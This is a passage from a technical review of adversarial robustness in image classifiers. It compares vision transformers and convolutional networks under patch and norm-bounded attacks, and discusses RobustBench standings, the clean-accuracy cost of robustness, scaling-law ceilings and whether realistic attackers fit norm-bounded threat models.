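The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, and the second increases with the attention the patch receives. When their gradients conflict, the attack removes the part of the attention gradient that would lower the classification loss. This method reduced the accuracy of DeiT-base, a larger version, to 19.0%, compared with 22.1% for cross-entropy alone and 63.5% for adding the two losses without this step.

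ResNets have no attention weights, so the team attacked the square patch with the largest average gradient. They tested the released models on 2,500 ImageNet images. Under 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.001, DeiT-small was 18.70 points ahead of ResNet-50. They report that it was 16.31 points behind under a one-patch attack, but the figures in their tables, 6.25% for DeiT-small and 24.00% for ResNet-50, differ by 17.75 points.

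These models had not trained with matched recipes, but the recipe cannot easily explain the reversal, because the same two networks changed places. The special attack was not essential either. The next table shows accuracy after one patch optimised with cross-entropy alone, for three ways of choosing the square:

| Network | Random square | Largest gradient | Most attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | 7.4% | 11.7% | 6.3% |
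| ResNet-50 | 31.6% | 24.0% | not applicable |
| DeiT-base | 24.8% | 24.7% | 22.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 32.1% | 22.6% | not applicable |

DeiT-small is clearly less robust than its convolutional counterpart even when the attacker picks a square at random. The larger pair, DeiT-base and ResNet-152, differ by half a point when the attacker uses the best square for each network, which is within the sampling error. The attention loss widens the gap to 3.7 points, and with two patches the gap is larger still, with 1.0% accuracy for DeiT-base and 7.4% for ResNet-152.

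Patch-Fool's results also suggest that the earlier attack missed many errors. Attacking a random square made the released DeiT-small fail on about 91% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 61.5% for Gu and colleagues' version, trained with the same recipe. Patch-Fool took far fewer but much larger steps, using an optimiser that adapts their size. Some of the difference may also arise because the update rule that Fu and colleagues describe does not clip the patch to valid colours, so some patches may contain values that no image file can hold.

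### How one token can dominate the others

Both teams blame attention. To update token $i$, a transformer first computes a score $Z_{ij}$ for every token $j$, then turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{Z_{ij}/T}}{\sum_k e^{Z_{ik}/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. DeiT-small has 197 tokens, one for each square of the image and an extra one used for the final prediction. If all the scores are equal, each token gets 0.5% of the weight. An attacker who raises one token's score by 5 gives it 43% of the weight, and raising it by 10 gives it 99%. The attacker then controls almost all of token $i$'s new value, and the same can happen to every other token in the same layer.

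In a convolutional network, a patch at first changes only the outputs near it, and its influence spreads gradually over many layers. In a transformer, an adversarial patch can draw the attention weights towards itself. Natural damage shifts them towards the intact squares instead, because nothing in particular makes a blurred or noisy square score highly. A very small change to every pixel barely moves the weights, and Fu and colleagues show an example in which the attention maps before and after PGD look nearly the same.

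To test the explanation, Gu and colleagues measured how much of the gradient fell inside the patch, which covers 0.5% of the image. The share was 2.0% on DeiT-small and 0.4% on ResNet-50. The largest single gradient value lay inside the patch in 8.3% of cases on DeiT-small and 0.2% on ResNet-50. This supports the explanation only weakly, since the largest value lay outside the patch in over 90% of cases while the attack succeeded in most of them.

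Experiments that change the network give stronger evidence. Raising the temperature $T$ makes it harder for one token to dominate. At $T = 2$, the score increases of 5 and 10 in the example would give weights of 6% and 43%. Gu and colleagues found that a higher temperature made transformers more robust to patches and rarely lowered clean accuracy. They also tested MLP-Mixer, which cuts the image into squares like a ViT but has no attention. One patch fooled it on 31.4% of images, about the same rate as for ResNet-50.

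Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, was about as robust to patches as the convolutional networks. But in Fu and colleagues' AutoAttack tests at 0.001, Swin-T, the smallest of their three Swin models, kept 35.8% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for DeiT-small and 25.4% for ResNet-50. The global attention that seems to help against faint changes may also make a model vulnerable to patches. Transformers therefore vary too much for one claim about either kind of robustness to cover them all.

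### Between a faint change and a full patch

Fu and colleagues built two variants of Patch-Fool to find where the ranking changes. The mild variant still attacks one square but limits how far each colour value may move:

| Largest change to any value | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| 32/255 | 45.8% | 35.2% |
| 64/255 | 30.8% | 29.2% |
| 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |
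| No limit | 6.3% | 24.0% |

The transformer goes from more robust than the ResNet to less robust somewhere between 64/255 and 128/255. Strengthening the patch beyond 64/255 gains only about five more points against the ResNet but about 25 against the transformer. This fits the attention explanation, in which a single square has limited influence in a convolutional network but can dominate a transformer once its attention score is high enough.

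The sparse variant limits the number of changed pixels instead of the size of the change. When an attacker changed 150 pixels (0.3% of the image) in a single square, accuracy was 26.8% for DeiT-small and 30.7% for ResNet-50. When the same number of pixels was spread over the whole image, accuracy was 14.0% for DeiT-small and 0.8% for ResNet-50. At 150 pixels, DeiT-small did worse than ResNet-50 only when the changes were concentrated, and at 25 pixels it did better in every arrangement.

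However, the sparse-attack figures are only loose upper bounds on accuracy under attack. With 25 pixels, ResNet-50 kept 38.5% accuracy when the attacker was limited to 32 squares and 49.2% when the attacker could use all of them. Every change allowed in the first case was also allowed in the second, so the second search must have missed some errors.

Gu and colleagues found ResNet-50 slightly more robust than DeiT-small to small changes. When they limited changes within one square to 8/255, their attack fooled DeiT-small on 4.1% of images and ResNet-50 on 2.9%. The Patch-Fool test gave the opposite ranking at the same limit, with success rates that work out at about 16% for DeiT-small and 33% for ResNet-50. Patch-Fool chose its squares, which helps explain why both rates are higher. The rankings more likely differ because the ResNet was trained with the transformer's recipe in one study and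 with an older recipe in the other. The exact limit at which the ranking flips should therefore not be expected to hold for other models.

### Adversarially trained and newer models

Evidence on adversarially trained models is thin. Fu and colleagues trained DeiT-tiny and ResNet-18 against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255, using a fast method, and attacked both again:

| Attack | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-18 |
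|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 60.1% |
| PGD at 2/255 | 41.8% | 37.2% |
| One patch | 22.5% | 23.5% |
| Two patches | 6.3% | 11.6% |
| Four patches | 0.7% | 2.7% |

The order still reverses, but with one patch the difference is only 25 images out of 2,500, too small to show which network does better. With two patches, the ResNet's lead is well outside the sampling error. Both networks are small, and DeiT-tiny has fewer than half as many parameters as ResNet-18, so the result is weak evidence about the large models at the top of current leaderboards. The adversarially trained models with detailed ImageNet-Patch results were all ResNet-50s, so they can't be used to compare convolutional networks with transformers.

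Under norm-bounded attacks, large transformers now lead on small images too. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained both designs for CIFAR-10 using 50 million generated images. After 2,000 epochs, their transformer kept 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 70.69% for a convolutional network with three times as many parameters. That gap is about one standard error. A larger transformer reached 74.97% after 10,000 epochs, but the convolutional network did not get the same extra training.

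*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* provides the closest evidence on recent models pre-trained on very large datasets. It tests 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Its attacks include colour shifts, geometric overlays and new backgrounds, all made without gradients. These are more like the natural corruptions that transformers handle well than like optimised patches. Only three of the models are convolutional, so the study cannot test the reversal.

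Other factors can easily pass for an effect of architecture. In one study, ten times more training data was associated with a 3.16-point lower attack success rate, but models with more data also tended to be larger. After separating the two effects, the study attributed a reduction of only 0.46 points to a tenfold increase in data and 12.53 points to a tenfold increase in model size. The choice of training images had an even larger effect. Under the strongest overlay in a ten-class test, an ordinary ResNet-50 had 26% accuracy and a ViT had 59%. After three epochs of training on a milder overlay, the ResNet-50 reached 87%.

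Chattopadhyay and colleagues attacked recent pre-trained transformers with patches in their 2026 tests of the STRAP-ViT defence, but included no convolutional networks for comparison. One of the transformers was DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million unlabelled images. None of these newer studies attacks a matched pair of large pre-trained networks, one convolutional and one transformer, with patches optimised for each, so it is unknown whether the reversal holds for such networks.

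Transformers also serve as the base classifier in certified patch defences. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe earlier work by Salman and colleagues, who found that a smoothed ViT could substantially raise certified robustness to patches while keeping nearly normal accuracy. A transformer can work well in such a defence even if it is highly vulnerable to patches on its own. In a masking defence, for example, the proof depends on the classifier's predictions when a mask hides the patch. The classifier then has to recognise an object with part of the image missing, and the transformers above were good at ignoring uninformative squares. The attacker can capture the model's attention only in masked copies of the image where the patch is still visible, and the proof holds even if the predictions on those copies are wrong.

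### Conditions for a fair comparison

Attributing a difference in robustness to architecture requires comparing networks that differ in little else. Size is the easiest factor to match, and it matters: by the scaling study's estimate, going from 25 million to 86 million parameters would by itself lower the success rate of its attacks by almost seven points. Training is harder to match, because the same network can train well with one training recipe and badly with another. A sensible approach is to use a common recipe if both networks train well with it, and otherwise to tune each network's recipe separately, with the same amount of data and the same number of tuning attempts. Reporting results for both the common recipe and each network's best recipe would show how much the comparison depends on this choice.

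Small details of the training recipe can also affect robustness to patches. When Gu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 with weight standardisation, which rescales the network's weights, one patch fooled it on 51.3% of images. Adding group normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, raised this to 71.1% and barely changed clean accuracy. Some of the ResNets in early comparisons used both techniques, while the transformers used neither.

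The two networks should have similar clean accuracy, so that robust accuracy and attack success rate give the same ranking. Testing only images that both networks classify correctly guarantees that the rankings agree, but leaves out harder images. The attacks on both networks should also have the same budget and the same choice of patch positions.

The two networks can be tested with different attacks. Patches at the squares with the largest gradients work well on ResNet-50 but less well on DeiT-small, where even random squares work better. Choosing squares by gradient for both networks would shrink the ResNet's lead from 17.75 to 12.3 points, and choosing them at random for both would raise it to 24.2. The tester should try several attacks on each network, run them until they converge, and keep the worst result for each image. Each network should be attacked directly, because images made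 to fool one may have little effect on the other. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' tests, PGD images made on ResNets lowered the accuracy of ViTs by at most 0.6 points.

Finally, the difference needs a confidence interval. If both networks face attacks on the same $N$ images, let $b$ be the number that only the first network gets right and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. The difference in robust accuracy is $(b-c)/N$, and its standard error is approximately

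$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}.$$

In the one-patch test of the adversarially trained pair, ResNet-18 led DeiT-tiny by 25 images out of 2,500, or 1 percentage point. If ResNet-18 alone was right on 263 images and DeiT-tiny alone on 238, the standard error would be 0.9 points, and the 95% interval would run from a 0.8-point lead for DeiT-tiny to a 2.8-point lead for ResNet-18. This interval covers only the choice of test images. Two training runs of the same network can also differ, so comparing the designs themselves requires several trained copies of each.

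## What high norm-bounded scores cost and what they predict

Robust accuracy on the standard benchmarks has risen substantially since 2018. But robust models still make more mistakes on ordinary images than the best models trained without attacks, and their scores measure accuracy only against attackers limited to small changes. Anyone deciding whether to use such a model needs to know how much accuracy it gives up and what else its score predicts.

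### Current standings

RobustBench (Croce and colleagues) ranks models by "best known accuracy", the lowest accuracy that any accepted attack has found. On its CIFAR-10 list as of April 2026, for $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255, the best model has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) introduced this model, which was trained mostly on computer-generated images. On the ImageNet list, for changes of up to 4/255, a Swin-L transformer ranks first, with 59.68% robust accuracy and 78.62% clean accuracy. The table shows the best score on each list by the end of each year.

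| Year | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | none listed |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 29.2% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 38.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 38.1% |
| 2022 | 66.6% | 47.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 59.7% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 59.7% |

Neither list has a model from after 2024. Much of the rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from more training images. The best listed model trained without extra or generated images has 58.09% robust accuracy, and a 2019 model that used extra data scored higher. On ImageNet, the top five models are within 1.2 points of one another, and the top two differ by six images out of 5,000.

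A higher CIFAR-10 score, 75.28%, also appears in the literature. It is the AutoAttack score of MeanSparse, which takes a finished robust model and suppresses small deviations of its internal features from their average. This can flatten the gradients that an attack needs. Evaluators therefore attacked it with BPDA, and accuracy fell to 73.10%. That is below the 73.71% of the original model without MeanSparse. RobustBench's lists show the same reversal on all four norm-bounded benchmarks:

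| Benchmark | Original model | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

A 2021 defence that added a differential-equation layer to a robust model had a similar problem. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but adversarial images made by attacking the original model lowered this to 64.20%, below the original model's 66.56%.

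At least two higher scores are missing from the lists, which depend on researchers submitting their models. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that a model with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images, scored 71.0% under AutoAttack on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the large transformer that Wu, Song and colleagues trained for 10,000 epochs reached 74.97%.

### The cost in clean accuracy

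Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary model's for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 robust models on four RobustBench lists, subtracting an ordinary model's clean accuracy from each robust model's. The table gives the average difference in percentage points for three choices of ordinary model.

| Benchmark | Robust models | Best ordinary model | Same or similar architecture | Exactly the same architecture |
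|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

These numbers come from the paper's tables. Some of its figure captions are inconsistent with the tables; for example, according to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy.

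Robustness accounts for only part of the accuracy gap between robust models and the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, the best ordinary model is CoCa, which reached 91.0% accuracy after training on a huge outside collection of captioned images. Nearly all the robust ImageNet models were trained on ImageNet alone. Comparing models with the same architecture is fairer, but exact matches were available for only 90 of the 186 models. For many others, Bunzel used a related network. The substitute for WideResNet-70-16, a common choice for robust CIFAR-10 models, has half the width and little more than half the depth. Its accuracy of 95.34% is probably too low a baseline, and three of the robust $\ell_2$ models exceed it.

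Even the exact matches don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the ordinary accuracies come from other people's training runs. Bunzel's baseline for WideResNet-28-10 is 96.0%, while the ordinary version on RobustBench has 94.78%. The averages also include failed defences. Among the exact matches on the main CIFAR-10 list, the model with the smallest loss, 2.18 points, is a ResNet-18 that gained almost no robustness, with 1.35% accuracy under AutoAttack.

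A robust WideResNet-28-10 from 2023, trained with 20 million generated images, has 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy. RobustBench's ordinary version has 94.78% clean accuracy, so the robust model loses 2.3 points on clean images and gains 67 points under attack. The loss looks larger as an error rate, which rises from 5.2% to 7.6%. An ordinary network trained on the same generated images might do better than 94.78%, so robust training could reduce clean accuracy by more than 2.3 points.

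The accuracy lost in making models robust has fallen over time. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, while the best ordinary accuracy rose only from 87.5% to 91.0%.

Combining two networks can recover some of the lost clean accuracy. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of a robust and an ordinary classifier, has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the top model. Its clean accuracy is almost 8 points higher and its robust accuracy less than 1 point lower, but it has to run both networks on every image.

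Adversarial training also takes more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### Is there a ceiling below 100%?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computation would eventually solve the CIFAR-10 benchmark. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied the quality of the images, which they measured by FID. FID is a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, and it is zero when they match perfectly.

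They then fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from these quantities. The main one is

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. $E$ is the loss that remains however large they become. $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality, and the other constants are the same for all the datasets.

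The formula accurately predicted losses for two sets of generated images not used to fit it. It also implied that earlier record-holders were too large for the number of images they had trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network with 79 million parameters on more images, using the same amount of computation as an earlier model with 267 million. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. A larger run then produced the 73.71% model.

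The formula predicts that robust accuracy will eventually level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors.

This extrapolation is much weaker than the short-range predictions. The 73.71% model took a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so the forecast covers a billionfold increase. The formula also assumes a constant $E$, and the data determine only its size. A simpler formula without a constant predicted a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations for one set of images. For the same images, the two formulas with a constant gave lowest possible losses of 0.55 and 0.56. The choice of formula therefore affects whether a ceiling appears.

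The experiments also covered only one family of convolutional networks and one training method. Wu, Song and colleagues' transformer still scores far below 90%, so it doesn't test the ceiling. But it suggests that changing the architecture can change scores in ways a formula fitted to WideResNets would not predict.

### When the original label no longer fits

A ceiling would make sense if some attacked images no longer showed the original object. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues saved the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best model. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified each one and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the unattacked versions.

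On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. Assuming they would also have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4 would have reached 85.31%.

The team called an image valid if at least two of the four classifiers got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of another class, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model. The rest showed no clear object.

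The drop in accuracy is too large to be chance, and each person's accuracy was at least 21% lower on the attacked images than on the unattacked ones. An $\ell_\infty$ change of 8/255 can therefore change what people see in a small CIFAR-10 image, and a model then loses robust accuracy for giving a reasonable answer.

The 90% figure is less certain. All three people were on the research team and knew what the study was about. Their mistakes on the unattacked versions account for roughly 3 to 4 points of the 9.5-point shortfall. The figure could also be wrong in the other direction, because they never saw the 7,371 images that the model got right. The attacks also weren't aimed at people, and an attack designed to fool a particular person might do more damage.

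The human result also depends on which model the attack targeted. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues, who found that images made to fool robust networks are more likely to fool people. A less robust model may be fooled by changes that would not fool a person. Both estimates are near 90%, which is consistent with bad labels causing the ceiling but could be a coincidence.

Removing the 727 invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49%. This is a useful correction for that model, but not a fair benchmark for comparing models. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images only among the model's failures, so removing them could only raise its score. A different model would fail on different images, which people would also have to check.

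Most later evidence on this question comes from small or informal tests. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes one in which a lecture audience looked at two attacked images and chose a class for each from a short list. Most people called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, as the model had. Because the test used only two selected images, it can't show how often an attack that misleads the model also misleads people.

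A model can also be too stable. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) searches for large, obvious changes that make an image unrecognisable without changing the model's correct answer. On CIFAR-10, the attacked model stayed at 100% accuracy while a separate classifier, used as a proxy for human viewers, fell to about 49%. A pilot with five people also suggested that the images were hard to recognise. Adversarial training did not make these attacks less successful. Robust accuracy cannot detect this failure, because it counts every unchanged answer as correct.

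### Images that split robust models

Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust models classify images as people do, using pictures designed to make two models disagree. They chose four adversarially trained ImageNet models: two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). For each pair, they assigned one class to each model, such as "lion" to the first and "golden retriever" to the second. They then searched for an image $x$ that minimised

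$$-\log f_1(A \mid x) - \log f_2(B \mid x),$$

where $f_1(A \mid x)$ is the probability that the first model gives its assigned class $A$, and $f_2(B \mid x)$ is the probability that the second gives class $B$. The total is close to zero only when both models are confident in different answers.

The search adjusted the inputs to BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, rather than the pixels directly, so the results contained object-like shapes instead of noise. An evolutionary algorithm tried 22 candidates at a time and moved towards the better ones for up to 500 rounds. It needed no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. The final set had 1,008 images, covering eight classes and all six pairs of models.

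Sixty people took part, and ten judged each image by choosing between its two assigned classes. Each of the four models agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another model. The majority vote of the other participants matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The models' agreement with people stayed near 50% even when people said they were certain.

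The two models always disagree, and a person must choose one of their answers, so each response matches exactly one model and the four scores must average 50%. The informative result is that no model stood out. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a model matching people's judgements would have scored about 86% to 88%, leaving the others well below 50%.

Images chosen this way are weak evidence of how often a model agrees with people in general. Suppose two models each agree with people on 99% of 10,000 photographs and make their 100 mistakes on different ones. The models then disagree with each other on 200 photographs, and each agrees with people on half of those, so a test using only these 200 would score both models at 50% instead of 99%. The experiment shows that such disagreements exist and that people usually have a clear view about them, but not how common they are.

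Models did better on images made without them. The original four scored 64.6% to 72.0% on images made to split the other models. Another 17 robust models from RobustBench agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap is better evidence of a general difference between these models and people, because nobody optimised the images against the 17 models. But the images were chosen for being difficult for robust classifiers, so 67.3% is not an estimate of agreement on ordinary photographs either.

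Among the 17 models, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people, but with so few models the study could have detected only a fairly strong correlation. It also included no ordinary models, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brought the models closer to people. Reznik and colleagues cite an earlier study by Golan and colleagues suggesting that it does. In that study, people tended to agree with the robust model on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images designed to make a robust model and an ordinary one disagree.

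This is consistent with the models' robustness scores. Adversarial training penalizes a model for changing its answer within a small distance of each training image. The generated images lay outside those regions, where the training does not directly constrain the model's answers.

### Do real attackers stay within a norm?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that the usual limits on how much an image can be changed rarely describe a real attacker. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, add a border or choose another picture. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a convincing real case in which the altered image had to be indistinguishable from the original, but found none.

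They also pointed out that an attacker can look for images the model already gets wrong, which makes the loss of clean accuracy a security problem. The most robust model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 unaltered test images, while the best ordinary model misclassifies about 50. An attacker who can choose among natural images therefore has more than twelve times as many to use against the robust model.

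In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) drew on industry experience and three case studies to conclude that actual attackers mostly use simple tactics to get past systems based on machine learning. They recommended describing attackers more precisely, including the resources an attack requires. A white-box attack with thousands of gradient steps may be a poor choice for someone who can succeed by trying a few variations by hand.

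The most direct reply from defenders of norm-bounded tests is that passing one is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. A low score is therefore a reason to distrust a model, even though a high score doesn't justify trusting it to handle stickers, cropping or a change of viewpoint.

Some attackers also have a reason to preserve the content. RobustBench's maintainers cite work on advertisement blocking and copyright detection. An advertiser wants people to see the advert, and someone uploading copied music wants it to sound right. But these attackers only have to keep the content usable, which may allow changes much larger than 8/255.

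Other replies concern benefits unrelated to security. The maintainers list transfer learning, which adapts a trained network to a new task, and interpretability. Salman and colleagues found in 2020 that adversarially trained ImageNet networks often adapt better than ordinary ones, despite their lower ImageNet accuracy. The gradients of robust models tend to highlight shapes that people recognise, while those of ordinary models look more like noise. However, recognisable gradients do not prove robustness, as the failure of the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence showed. Both benefits are reasons to study adversarial training, but researchers can measure them without relying on robust accuracy.

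Evidence is mixed on whether norm-bounded training helps against other image changes. The billion-parameter model in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, beat the previous best $\ell_\infty$-trained models by about 14 points under $\ell_2$ attacks and 13 under $\ell_1$. The effect on accuracy under natural damage, such as fog, is less predictable. In an example by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model kept 74.4% accuracy in the heaviest simulated fog, while three robust models kept 22.0% to 38.8%. But averaged over many kinds of damage, three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models on their list score 76.8% to 82.8%, against 73.5% for the ordinary one. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained WideResNet scores 36.1%, against 39.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

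Whether a robust model is worth its cost therefore depends partly on how common norm-bounded attacks are. Suppose a share $q$ of all images comes from such attackers and an ordinary model gets all of those wrong. Let $c_o$ and $c_r$ be the clean accuracies of the ordinary and robust models, and $r$ the robust model's accuracy under attack. The robust model gives more correct answers overall when

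$$q > \frac{c_o - c_r}{c_o - c_r + r}.$$

The threshold is 3.4% for the two WideResNet-28-10 models, with clean accuracies of 94.78% and 92.44% and a robust accuracy of 67.31%. It rises to 5.0% with Bunzel's baseline of 96.0%, and to 7.3% for the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model and the top model on RobustBench. The calculation counts all errors equally, so a lower threshold makes sense if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake. Images attacked in other ways count towards $q$ only if the robust model also does better on them.
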